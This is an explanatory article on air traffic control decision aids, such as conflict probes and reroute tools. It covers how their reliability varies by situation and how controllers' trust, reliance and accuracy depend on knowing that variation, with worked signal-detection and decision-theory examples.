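# How situation-specific reliability information shapes operators' trust and use of automated air traffic control decision aids

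## Air traffic control decision aids, reliability and trust

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a required minimum distance apart, usually 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in high-altitude airspace. A conflict is a predicted loss of that separation. Controllers do part of this work with decision aids, software that gives a judgement or recommendation the controller can accept or reject. No aid predicts conflicts perfectly, and most are right more often in some situations than in others. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested whether controllers use an aid better when they know about these differences.

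A controller in charge of one block of airspace, called a sector, might get an alert that two airliners, still more than 100 miles apart, will pass too close to each other in about twelve minutes. The controller can trust the alert and turn one of the aircraft now, which wastes fuel and radio time if the turn is unnecessary. Comparing headings and altitudes first takes attention away from other flights in the sector. The controller can also assume the two will pass safely and do nothing, but if the alert is correct, this leaves less time and fewer ways to separate them.

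In the United States, *Decision Support Tools*, a chapter of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedures for controllers, requires them to evaluate each such alert and act as early as practical. They must also rank alerts against their other duties, so a busy controller still has to judge which alerts to look at first.

### Three kinds of aid

The alert in this example comes from a conflict probe, an aid that projects flight paths and warns of conflicts. The probe in US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, computes each aircraft's expected path from its current flight plan, radar track and performance characteristics, and from the forecast winds. It issues an alert when two paths come too close or when one enters restricted airspace. Probes of this type look up to 20 minutes ahead; a separate short-range alert covers the last one to three minutes.

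According to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), a red alert means a predicted minimum separation of 5 nautical miles or less, yellow means between 5 and roughly 12, and blue marks a problem with airspace. Many yellow alerts therefore concern aircraft that would never break the separation minimum. The controller can enter a possible instruction as a "trial plan", and the probe tests it for new conflicts before the controller gives it to a pilot.

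Conflict resolution advisories supply a solution, whereas trial planning leaves the controller to think of one. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013) tested such a tool, built by the research organisation MITRE, with twelve working controllers in a simulator. The tool uses the probe's predicted paths and conflicts to produce a ranked list of manoeuvres. In one sample display, the top entry was to turn one aircraft five degrees to the right and, two minutes later, send it direct to a point further along its route. The next entries were, in order, a descent to 33,000 feet for either aircraft, small changes of speed and a sharper turn.

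Such a tool relies on the probe, so the probe's errors can make its advice wrong. If the probe misjudges a climb, the advisory may solve a conflict that does not exist or steer an aircraft into one the probe missed. Advice can also fail for other reasons. In the simulation, controllers passed over some top-ranked altitudes because they broke the convention that assigns altitudes by direction of flight.

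Tools that reroute traffic around weather work on a longer timescale, and their first users are often airline staff and traffic managers. Dispatchers plan wide detours around forecast storms before take-off, and these detours become outdated as the weather moves. NASA's *Dynamic Weather Routes Tool* searches every 12 seconds for flights that could save at least five minutes by flying straight to a later point on their route. It then inserts up to two waypoints to keep clear of storms. If the new route still saves at least five minutes, the tool lists the flight for the user, along with the time saved and any traffic conflicts or congestion on the way.

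Tech Briefs, NASA's technology magazine, reported in 2015 that the routing tool receives radar data every 12 seconds, storm forecasts every five minutes and wind forecasts every hour. Some of its inputs can therefore be older than others. In a trial at American Airlines that began in 2012, staff rated 64% of the proposed routes acceptable. When they changed or rejected a route, it was usually because it ran too close to weather or to the streams of arrivals merging for Dallas and Houston.

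Newer tools extend this kind of planning. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*, developed with the FAA and three large airlines, is meant to replace reroutes that people negotiate by voice, one flight at a time. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a planning layer that combines schedules, demand and weather, with first operations in autumn 2026. Controllers remain responsible for separation. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) put the cost of the FAA's efficiency drive at $875 million and noted critics' view that it would leave bigger problems in air traffic control unsolved. By November the agency had deployed an AI-powered system nationwide (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*).

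### What "reliable" can mean

A probe is right if it correctly predicts whether two aircraft would lose separation without intervention, which is a fairly clear standard. The standard for a reroute is closer to whether a competent user would accept it, so it is less definite and depends on who is judging. For both aids, three different figures can describe how often the aid is right, and a hypothetical probe shows how they differ.

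Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 pairs of aircraft as conflict or no conflict. In 800 of the pairs, both aircraft fly level, and the probe classifies 760 of them correctly. In the other 200, at least one aircraft is climbing or descending, and the probe classifies 140 correctly.

The probe is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so its overall reliability is 90%. Its situation-specific reliability, meaning how often it is right in one recognisable kind of case, is 95% for pairs of aircraft in level flight and 70% for climbing or descending pairs. A controller who knows only the overall figure will underestimate the probe in level flight and overestimate it when aircraft are climbing or descending.

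Case-by-case confidence is the aid's own estimate of how likely a particular piece of advice is to be right. The probe might show 85% beside its answer for an airliner climbing at a steady rate, and 55% for one whose climb rate keeps changing. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) counted such graded statements of certainty among the features of more advanced automation. They can separate cases that the label "climbing" groups together. But unlike the 95% and the 70%, which come from counting outcomes, the 85% is a prediction, and the software can be wrong about its own accuracy as well as about the aircraft.

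Controllers already work with a rough form of situation-specific reliability information. When current wind forecasts are missing, FAA procedures let them keep using the probe "with appropriate recognition that alert and trajectory data may be affected", but leave them to judge how much less to trust it.

### Trust and reliance

A controller's trust in an aid is different from their reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the user does with the aid's advice.

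Lee and See connect trust and use through a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. A controller who trusts the resolution advisories may still not open the menu for lack of time. Operators who are confident in their own skill and doubt the automation tend to work by hand, while those with little self-confidence tend to rely on the automation. A study that measures only trust ratings or only behaviour can therefore miss a change in the other.

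Operators can rely on a decision aid too much and accept wrong advice (misuse), or too little and reject correct advice (disuse). Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew kept trusting the navigation system after it failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The National Research Council adds that the failure was silent and that the crew did not check other sources of position, which would have shown the drift. As an example of disuse, the Council cites early cockpit systems that warned of terrain and nearby aircraft. Software faults caused so many false alarms that pilots were inclined to trust the warnings less than they deserved.

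Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and the aid's actual reliability. Trusting an aid more than its reliability warrants is called overtrust and invites misuse, while trusting it too little invites disuse. Users with well-calibrated trust still make errors. For example, if an aid is wrong one time in ten, a controller who can do no better and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones may sensibly accept them all, and will be wrong equally often.

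Calibrating trust to an overall reliability figure is also a coarse standard, and Lee and See add finer ones. Resolution is how much trust changes when the aid's ability changes. If the probe's reliability drops from 95% to 70% and a controller's trust rating barely changes, resolution is poor. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or modes instead of the whole system, so that a controller might trust the probe's conflict alerts but doubt its airspace alerts. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in ability from moment to moment, including those that come with a new situation, such as moving from a level pair to a climbing pair.

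People can partly match their trust to an automated system's reliability without help. In studies of simulated process plants that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Adjusting to changes in reliability over time seems harder. Trust has inertia. A fault affects it most at first, and the effect then fades roughly exponentially. An equation of this form accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance in one study. Trust also tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour. Some people adjust their trust a great deal as the automation's ability changes, while others hardly adjust it at all.

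These findings suggest that an error about a climbing aircraft may lower a controller's trust in the probe for the next several alerts, including alerts about level aircraft, for which the probe is most reliable. The controller could learn this difference in reliability from experience, but only by using the probe enough, and Lee and See point out that people seldom use an aid they distrust. Telling the controller about the difference directly is a way to avoid this problem. Lee and See also caution that making information available is not enough, because trust depends on quick categorising and feeling as well as analysis.

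The kind of information also matters. Reliability figures describe how well an aid performs, while transparency information shows how it reached its advice, for example by displaying the climb rate it assumed. A controller might use that to work out when the aid will fail, but the display doesn't give the probability that the advice is right.

### Scoring the controller's judgement

Researchers use signal detection theory, a standard way to score yes-or-no decisions, to tell whether information has improved people's judgement or only made them more cautious. Reporting a conflict is a hit if there is one and a false alarm if there isn't. Not reporting a conflict is a miss if there is one and a correct rejection if there isn't.

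Two quantities summarise these outcomes. Sensitivity is how well a person tells conflicts from non-conflicts. Bias is how far the person leans towards one answer regardless. With *H* for the share of conflicts reported and *F* for the share of non-conflicts wrongly reported, the usual measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) for sensitivity, and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] for bias,

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. A *d*′ of zero is guessing. A negative *c* means a lean towards reporting conflicts. The table shows three invented controllers who each judge 100 conflicts and 100 non-conflicts.

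| Controller | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 93 | 7 | 30 | 70 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Chloe | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 3.0 | 0 |

Ben catches more conflicts than Ana because he says "conflict" more readily, so he also raises more false alarms. His sensitivity, or ability to tell conflicts from non-conflicts, is no better than hers. Chloe has greater sensitivity, since she catches as many conflicts as Ben with far fewer false alarms.

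Because missing a collision course is so dangerous, designers set the thresholds of conflict alerts low, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. When hazards are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. The National Research Council gives the example of a warning system that catches 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5.9% of safe cases. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, the system gives about 59 false alarms for each true one. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true, is under 2%. Yet its overall reliability is about 94%, and a useless system that never gave an alert would be 99.9% reliable. Overall reliability is therefore a poor measure of an aid that detects rare events.

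Experiments also use these terms to describe how well a person can tell right advice from wrong. A hit means accepting right advice, and a miss means rejecting it, which is disuse. A false alarm means accepting wrong advice, which is misuse, and a correct rejection means rejecting wrong advice. The same action can have different labels in the two schemes. For example, if the probe shows no conflict for a pair of aircraft that are converging and the controller agrees, the controller's response is a miss in conflict detection but a false alarm in judging advice.

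Situation-specific information can raise sensitivity in this second sense even when the controller knows nothing else about a case. A controller who accepts all 1,000 answers from the invented probe has no sensitivity to its errors. One who accepts its answers on level pairs and rejects those on climbing and descending pairs accepts 84% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones. This second controller avoids 60 wrong answers but also rejects 140 right ones.

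## Why an aid is more reliable in some situations than in others

The hypothetical probe above was correct for 95% of pairs in level flight but only 70% of pairs with a climbing or descending aircraft. The accuracy of real probes also varies, because they build each alert in several steps and the error each step adds depends on the traffic.

### From radar track to alert

A conflict probe begins with each aircraft's current position and flight plan. Radar positions are always slightly wrong. To simulate these errors in a test of the US probe, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, added errors of 25 feet to an aircraft's distance from the radar and 0.23 degrees to its direction. At 100 nautical miles from the radar, an error of 0.23 degrees shifts the aircraft's reported position by about 0.4 nautical miles. Position errors also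 make estimates of speed and heading less accurate, and the probe uses those estimates to predict the aircraft's path many minutes ahead.

An outdated flight plan can be a larger problem. If a pilot steers around a storm, or a controller turns an aircraft without updating the plan in the computer, the probe projects a path the aircraft is not flying. The older version of the US software even started the projected path from the aircraft's flight plan position, but a revised version starts it from the last radar position.

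Next, the probe projects each path forward. Prandini, an engineer at the Politecnico di Milano, names wind as the main source of uncertainty in an aircraft's motion, ahead of errors in tracking, navigation and control. Flight computers correct sideways drift, so an airliner usually stays within about a mile of its planned track. But in cruise the computers hold a steady speed through the air, not over the ground. If the tailwind forecast is wrong, the aircraft gets further ahead of or behind its predicted position every minute.

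A 20-knot error in the forecast tailwind puts an aircraft 3.3 nautical miles from its predicted position after 10 minutes and 6.7 after 20, which is more than the separation minimum. *Differing Air Traffic Controller Responses to Similar Trajectory Prediction Errors* analyses a 2013 simulation in which NASA researchers used wind forecasts that were 20 knots too high and 20 knots too low.

The same error in the wind forecast affects the predicted distance between two aircraft more in some encounters than in others. Two aircraft on the same route in the same wind both run early or late, so the predicted gap between them stays about right. When routes cross at right angles, an unforecast wind along one route speeds up one aircraft but hardly changes the progress of the other, so much of the error carries over into the predicted distance between them.

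Climbs and descents add vertical error. To predict a climb, the probe needs the aircraft's weight, engine thrust and climbing speed, some of which it must estimate. If it predicts that an airliner will climb at 2,000 feet per minute and the aircraft climbs at only 1,500, after four minutes the airliner will be 2,000 feet lower than predicted, which is twice the vertical separation minimum. Descent predictions also depend on when the pilot starts down. These problems don't arise for an aircraft in level flight until it leaves its altitude.

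The probe can use two projected paths to work out how close the aircraft will come. The simplest method treats both paths as exact. Prandini warns that this can miss many conflicts, since a small error may turn a predicted gap of 6 nautical miles into a real one of 4. Other methods allow for the worst case or calculate a probability. The US probe draws a box around each aircraft's predicted position and gives a yellow alert if the boxes, rather than the paths themselves, come too close. Larger boxes catch more conflicts but also produce more false alarms. In the revised software, the boxes start small and grow with the look-ahead time, as the likely error does.

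Finally, the US probe times its alerts by likelihood, showing likelier conflicts earlier. In its standard setting, conflicts that the software treats as certain appear 20 minutes ahead, those with a 50% likelihood appear 15 minutes ahead, and the least likely appear about 10 minutes ahead. FAA engineers recommended a setting that holds back more alerts, so that even a conflict with a 90% likelihood appears only 8 minutes ahead. Waiting gives the probe newer data and removes some false alarms, but it leaves the controller less time to act. The older software calculated the likelihood once and then waited to release the alert. The revised software recalculates it just before release and keeps waiting if the likelihood has dropped.

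### Free flight

All of this assumes that pilots mostly follow their plans. Under the free flight proposal, pilots would choose and change their own paths in real time. In *Air Traffic Controller Trust in a Conflict Probe during Free Flight*, Metzger, Parasuraman and colleagues (1998) expected this to make traffic more complex, so controllers would need better automated conflict detection. They also recognized that it might make a conflict probe less useful, because pilots could resolve their own conflicts or create new ones.

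Suppose a conflict probe warns that two aircraft will come too close in twelve minutes. If one of the pilots has already noticed the other aircraft and turns a few degrees, the alert becomes a false alarm. If a third pilot then climbs to find smoother air and crosses another aircraft's path, the probe cannot predict that conflict until the climb begins. A better wind forecast would not prevent either error, because both depend on decisions the pilots have not yet made. A longer look-ahead leaves more time for such decisions. A later experiment, set in free flight, where pilots choose their own routes, told users in advance when a probe would be less reliable.

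### When conflicts are rare

Even if prediction errors stayed the same everywhere, a probe's alerts would be more likely to be correct in some sectors than in others because the base rate, the share of aircraft pairs that are really in conflict, varies. The table shows results for 10,000 pairs, using a probe with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | 10% of pairs conflict | 1% of pairs conflict |
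|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alerts | 950 | 95 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 68% | 16% |
| Missed conflicts among pairs without an alert | 50 of 8,600 (0.6%) | 5 of 9,410 (0.05%) |
| Share of all pairs classified correctly | 95% | 95% |

With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the base rate, the positive predictive value is

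*Hp* / [*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*)].

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but a controller should expect two in three alerts to be true in the first sector and only about one in six in the second. The absence of an alert is more reliable in the second sector, where it is wrong about 1 time in 1,900, compared with about 1 in 170 in the first. A controller who moves from a busy crossing point to a quiet sector therefore has reason to trust alerts less, but to be more confident that there is no conflict when the software gives no alert.

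### How the FAA measured its probe

Controllers prevent most conflicts, so recorded traffic contains few for testing a conflict probe. FAA engineers therefore shifted recorded flights in time, so that aircraft that had passed hours apart now came close to each other, and ran the probe on the altered traffic. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) used the engineers' results to calculate several measures of accuracy.

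The Washington data contained about 17,000 encounters, meaning pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The Chicago data contained about 11,000, defined by limits of 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet. The probe almost never missed a conflict completely, so the engineers counted late alerts as misses.

The Washington tests covered 30 combinations of settings and software changes, and the table gives the best figure any combination reached on each measure. The tests for Chicago compared rules for deciding whether a flight was on its route, and excluded encounters in which an aircraft was well off its route.

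| Measure | Washington, baseline | Washington, best result | Chicago, all flights | Chicago, off-route flights set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all encounters | 91.8% | 96.4% | 87.6% | 94.8% |
| Correct, without correct rejections | 10.4% | 19.2% | 11.9% | 24.4% |
| Hit rate | 91.6% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 98.9% |
| False alarm rate | 8.2% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 10.5% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 24.5% |

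In the Chicago columns, the false alarm rate fell by more than half and alerts were true twice as often when aircraft that had strayed from their routes were excluded. Controllers can often see that an aircraft is off its route, so they could act on this difference in reliability.

Even the best results leave about four false alarms for every true alert in Washington, down from about nine. The ratio is still high mainly because conflicts were rare. The published rates imply that only about 1% of the Washington encounters and just under 2% of the Chicago encounters were conflicts.

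Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether the probe was accurate enough for its alerts to appear on the main radar display. At the time, they appeared only on a second screen, which a controller working alone might hardly look at. The researchers compared the probe's accuracy with a minimum useful reliability of about 65%, an uncertain estimate they drew from experiments with other kinds of automation. The probe was well above this minimum when they counted all encounters, but far below it when they gave no credit for correct rejections.

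Neither way of counting is quite fair. Two aircraft 24 nautical miles and 3,000 feet apart would not worry any controller, so the probe should get little credit for not alerting to them. It should get credit for not alerting when two aircraft look likely to conflict but then pass safely. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which encounters belong in the test. They thought positive predictive value might be the most natural measure for controllers, but they could not set a minimum for it because the earlier experiments showed no reliable link between it and the benefit of automation.

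Willems and colleagues designed a 2016 simulation to test directly how an aid's reliability affects controllers. Eight controllers each worked busy traffic alone. The team planned to vary reliability across five levels, from 59.9% to 85.7%, by changing the size of the boxes around predicted aircraft positions. Smaller boxes would raise reliability, mainly by removing false alerts. A set-up fault left the boxes the same size in every run, so the study cannot show how controllers respond to the five levels.

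The team could still analyse six of each controller's twelve runs, which compared the older software with the revised version and the main display with the second screen. Putting alerts on the main display more than halved the time controllers took to correct a poor altitude instruction, but observers rated the controllers' awareness of the traffic slightly lower. Controllers complained of nuisance alerts when the older software put yellow as well as red alerts on the main display. They reported none with the revised software, which put only red alerts there.

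Once a controller acts on an alert, nobody can see whether the alert was right. To check each alert, the team also reran the traffic at high speed, using the recorded commands of the people playing the pilots only up to the moment of the alert. The distance between the two aircraft in the rerun showed what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

### Scoring near-conflicts

Such a check still needs a definition of a conflict. Under the legal definition, an alert is a hit if the two aircraft pass 4.9 nautical miles apart at the same altitude and a false alarm if they pass 5.1 apart. Controllers do not see a sharp difference between the two. One controller in the 2016 simulation looked at a pair about 6 nautical miles apart and asked, "How are you two not red?" The second screen showed a yellow alert for the pair, but the controller was not looking at it and thought the probe had missed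 a conflict.

In the discussion afterwards, several controllers wanted warnings of near-conflicts, though their preferred limits ranged from 5.5 to 8 nautical miles. The right limit also depends on conditions, since a gap of 5.5 nautical miles may be comfortable in clear, smooth air but not in turbulence.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, proposed a way to score such cases by degree. They give each event a value *s* between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a conflict. In their air traffic example, a collision has a value of 1, a separation of 5 nautical miles has 0.90, 6 has 0.87, 10 has 0.50, and anything beyond about 20 has 0. The response also gets a value, *r*, which could be the probe's confidence that there is a conflict. Each event then divides into four parts:

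- hit = min(*s*, *r*)
- miss = max(*s* − *r*, 0)
- false alarm = max(*r* − *s*, 0)
- correct rejection = min(1 − *s*, 1 − *r*)

The parts always add to 1. If an event has a conflict value of 0.8 and the probe responds with 0.9, the outcome is 0.8 of a hit, 0.1 of a false alarm and 0.1 of a correct rejection. For a yes-or-no alert, *r* is 1 or 0. An alert about a pair that passes 6 nautical miles apart therefore counts as 0.87 of a hit and 0.13 of a false alarm, but under ordinary scoring it would be a full false alarm.

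The hit rate is the sum of the partial hits divided by the sum of the *s* values. The false alarm rate is the sum of the partial false alarms divided by the sum of the 1 − *s* values. In the paper's worked example, the hit rate is 7.00/9.05, or 77.3%, and the false alarm rate is 2.35/9.95, or 23.6%. The usual formula for sensitivity then gives a *d*′ of 1.47.

Someone has to choose the values, and another researcher might give 10 nautical miles 0.3 instead of 0.5. Parasuraman and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a sharp cut-off can be just as arbitrary. They also point out a bias in their own method. If an event has a value of 0.6 and an aid can only answer yes or no, even the best answer counts as 0.4 of a false alarm. Comparing a yes-or-no aid with one that gives graded answers would therefore be unfair to the yes-or-no aid.

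The choice of scoring makes a large difference. On the Washington data, FAA engineers based the degree of conflict on the distance between the aircraft, and the strength of the probe's response on the predicted distance and the warning time. The best positive predictive value was 34.8% with this scoring, compared with 19.8% under the legal definition, and the baseline roughly doubled, from 10.5% to 21.5%. Many of the false alarms evidently involved aircraft that came fairly close. Anyone who tells controllers that a probe is "20% reliable" in some situation should therefore also tell them what counted as a conflict.

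### Prediction error, reliance and trust

Some aids give estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. If an aid estimates that a flight will be 40 seconds late, a user may find the estimate helpful if it is wrong by 5 seconds but misleading if it is wrong by 50. Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, studied how controllers handle this kind of error.

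Hunt used a NASA simulation in which retired controllers guided arrivals towards Atlanta and tried to deliver each one to a set point within about 25 seconds of its scheduled time. The display showed how early or late each aircraft would be, and the software suggested a speed on request. Six conditions combined errors in the wind forecast, from none to large, with errors in predicting where aircraft would begin their descent. The controllers worked each condition twice, in 55-minute runs.

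Hunt measured reliance as the difference between the suggested speed and the speed the controller gave the pilot. After each run, the controllers rated eight statements about trust in the automation on a seven-point scale.

The difference in speed was related to the delay on the display when all six conditions were combined, but in only two of the conditions individually. Both had realistic descent errors, one with moderate wind errors and the other with large ones. Hunt concluded that the controllers had adjusted their reliance as the automation's accuracy changed.

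Trust changed less, and the error condition had no significant overall effect on the ratings. Positive statements were still rated about 3.9 points higher than negative ones. Ratings of the positive statements did shift in the condition with realistic descent errors and large wind errors. Hunt took this as evidence that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

The evidence that controllers adjusted their behaviour is weak. The speed analysis used only three controllers, and the relationship did not appear when both kinds of error were large, where adjustment would matter most. A significant result in one condition but not in another also does not prove that behaviour differed between them. Hunt suggests that the steady trust ratings may reflect how well these experienced controllers coped. *Case Study*, a separate paper on simulated arrivals, found signs that prediction errors did affect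 safety.

Hunt left a fourth controller out of the analysis because that controller stopped using the speed suggestions after the second run. When asked later, the controller complained that the tool was "jumping all over the place", even in the runs with no added error. Hunt treats this as a case of disuse.

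## When situation-specific information should change a decision

Whether it is sensible to give up on an aid, as one of Hunt's controllers did, depends on how often the aid is right and how often the user would be right without it. One standard for comparison is an ideal user, who always makes the choice most likely to be correct.

### Following the aid or deciding alone

Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether two aircraft will conflict. It is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so its overall reliability is 80%. A user working alone is right in 75% of cases of either kind. For now, assume the user must either accept the aid's answer or ignore it.

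A user who knows only the overall figure should follow the aid every time, because the aid's 80% is better than the user's own 75%. A user who knows both figures, and can tell an easy case from a hard one, should follow the aid in easy cases and decide alone in hard ones. This gives 95% on half the cases and 75% on the other half, or 85% overall. The table adds two other aids for the same user.

| Aid's reliability (easy / hard) | Overall reliability | Best choice knowing only the overall figure | Best choice knowing the situation | Gain |
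|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 65% | 80% | Always follow: 80% | Follow in easy cases only: 85% | 5 points |
| 98% / 82% | 90% | Always follow: 90% | Always follow: 90% | None |
| 70% / 50% | 60% | Never follow: 75% | Never follow: 75% | None |

The 90% aid is better than the user even in hard cases, and the 60% aid is worse than the user even in easy ones. Knowing the situation doesn't change the best choice with either aid, so it cannot improve the score.

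When easy and hard cases are equally common, a short formula gives the gain. Let *r* be the aid's overall reliability, *u* the user's accuracy alone, and *g* the distance from the overall figure to the figure for each situation (15 points for the 80% aid). Then

gain = ½(*g* − |*r* − *u*|), or zero if this is negative.

If *g* is 15 points and the user is right 75% of the time, the gain is 7.5 points when the aid's overall reliability is also 75%. The gain drops to 5 points at 70% or 80%, 2.5 points at 65% or 85%, and zero at 60%. Situation-specific information should therefore help most when the aid is about as good as the user, and little or not at all when the aid is much better or much worse.

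The most favourable level of reliability therefore depends on the user. An expert who is right 90% of the time without the aid would gain 4 percentage points in accuracy from knowing that the 90%-reliable aid is right in 98% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones.

The gain from overruling the aid also depends on how common the hard cases are. If only one case in six is hard, an aid that is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones has an overall reliability of 90%. The user who is right 75% of the time should still overrule it in hard cases, which raises accuracy by 10 points in those cases and by about 1.7 points overall. An aid with high overall reliability can therefore still be less accurate than the user in some kinds of cases.

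Whether a controller should ignore an aid where it is less reliable depends largely on how accurate the controller is in those cases. The hypothetical probe described earlier was right for 70% of climbing and descending pairs, which made up 200 of every 1,000 pairs. A controller who can judge 75% of those 200 correctly would get 10 more right by ignoring the probe, but one who can judge only 65% correctly would get 10 fewer right.

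### Users who find the same cases hard

The example assumed that the user is equally good in both situations, but whatever makes a case hard for the aid may also make it hard for the user. Suppose the user still averages 75%, but is right in 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. The aid is now better in both, at 95% and 65%, so the user should always follow it and gains nothing from knowing which situation applies.

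If the user is instead right in 70% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, the best policy is to follow the aid in easy cases and the user's own judgment in hard ones. This gives 95% accuracy in easy cases and 80% in hard ones, or 87.5% overall, which is 7.5 percentage points higher than always following the aid.

When a probe's predictions are unreliable, an air traffic controller may or may not have better information. A probe predicts climbs poorly partly because it has to estimate the aircraft's weight, and the controller may not know the weight either. But if a controller has just turned an aircraft without updating its flight plan in the computer, the controller knows where it is going, while the probe is still using the old plan. A warning that the probe is unreliable is more useful in the second case, because the controller can rely on that knowledge instead.

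Users also need to know how accurate they are themselves. Suppose a user is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 85%. If told only that an aid is right 80% of the time, this user would work alone and score 75%. If told instead that the aid is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, the user would rely on it in easy cases, work alone in hard ones, and score 85%. The mistaken belief does no harm here because both 75% and 85% lie between the aid's two figures.

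The same information, though accurate, can also make decisions worse. With the aid that is right in 98% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones, the overconfident user would follow the overall figure of 90% and be right 90% of the time. If told that the aid is right in only 82% of hard cases, the user would overrule it in those cases, mistakenly expecting to do better, and be right 86.5% of the time overall.

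### Combining two judgements

A controller can treat an alert and the picture on the radar display as two pieces of evidence, rather than choosing between the aid's answer and their own. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compare several models of how people might do this. In Robinson and Sorkin's (1985) contingent criterion model, the user sees the aid's answer and then adjusts how much evidence to require before agreeing or disagreeing.

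How readily a user should overrule the aid depends on the odds that it is right. If conflicts and non-conflicts are equally common, an answer from a 95% reliable aid is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong. The user should overrule it only if their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 19 to 1. At 65% reliability, the odds are less than 2 to 1, so moderate evidence is enough. A user who knows only the overall figure of 80% will apply odds of 4 to 1 to every case, and so will overrule the aid too readily in easy cases and too reluctantly in hard ones.

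When conflicts are rare, the probability that an alert is correct (its positive predictive value) can be well below 50%. The controller then needs much stronger evidence from the radar display before concluding that a conflict is real.

Situation-specific information is less valuable when users combine their own judgement with the aid's, because they can already use their own evidence to catch some of the aid's mistakes. Suppose the user's errors are independent of the aid's and signal detection theory describes the user's judgement. The user who is right 75% of the time can then reach 83.7% accuracy knowing only that the aid is right in 80% of cases, and 86.1% knowing the two separate figures. The gain is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5 when the user had to choose one judgement or the other.

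The gain rises from zero to about 0.7 points for the 90% aid and 1 point for the 60% aid. The information now helps with all three aids in the table, though it still helps most with the 80% aid.

An aid that reports how strong its evidence is, instead of only yes or no, allows a better combination. The ideal user averages the two judgements and gives more weight to the more sensitive one. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is

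*d*′ = √(*d*′<sub>user</sub>² + *d*′<sub>aid</sub>²).

If a user is right 75% of the time (*d*′ = 1.35), an aid is right 80% of the time (*d*′ = 1.68), and their errors are independent, the combined *d*′ is 2.16, or about 86% correct. In air traffic control, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The controller and the probe use the same radar data and often the same flight plan, so an error in either source can mislead both.

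### When a check is worth the time

So far the user's own judgement has cost nothing. In practice, a controller who checks one piece of advice has less time for everything else. Checking is worthwhile if the expected saving from the errors it catches is greater than its cost:

*e* × *q* × *L* > *C*,

where *e* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check catches and corrects the error, *L* is the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *C* is the cost of the check. Dividing both sides by *qL* shows that a user should check whenever the chance of error is greater than *C*/(*qL*).

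Workload changes both *C* and *q*. When a user is busy, each check delays other tasks, and a hurried check is more likely to miss the error. The next table uses the aid that is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and assumes that an uncaught error adds ten minutes of work. The last two columns give the best policy and its average loss per case from checks and uncaught errors combined.

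| Workload | Cost of a check | Errors a check catches | Check if chance of error exceeds | Knowing only that 20% of advice is wrong | Knowing that 5% or 35% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 s | 90% | 2% | Check everything: 22 s | Check everything: 22 s |
| Moderate | 30 s | 80% | 6% | Check everything: 54 s | Check hard cases: 51 s |
| High | 90 s | 60% | 25% | Check nothing: 120 s | Check hard cases: 102 s |
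| Extreme | 240 s | 50% | 80% | Check nothing: 120 s | Check nothing: 120 s |

Under light workload, the user has time to check everything, so it doesn't matter which advice is more doubtful. Under extreme workload, even a 35% chance of error doesn't justify a check. Situation-specific reliability information helps between these extremes. Under moderate workload, it lets the user skip checking advice on easy cases, which is probably right. Under high workload, it shows which advice still deserves a check when the user would otherwise check nothing.

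Experimenters can design a task so that checking information takes time. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a study for the FAA, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) had novices reroute simulated flights around storms. The software waited three seconds before showing the details of any route a participant asked about. Participants had four minutes to reroute five flights, each with six open routes, and lost points if they ran over. In scenarios without recommendations, checking every route would have added 90 seconds of delays. The researchers wanted participants to be selective. Those who had learned when the aid was reliable did better than the others only under high workload.

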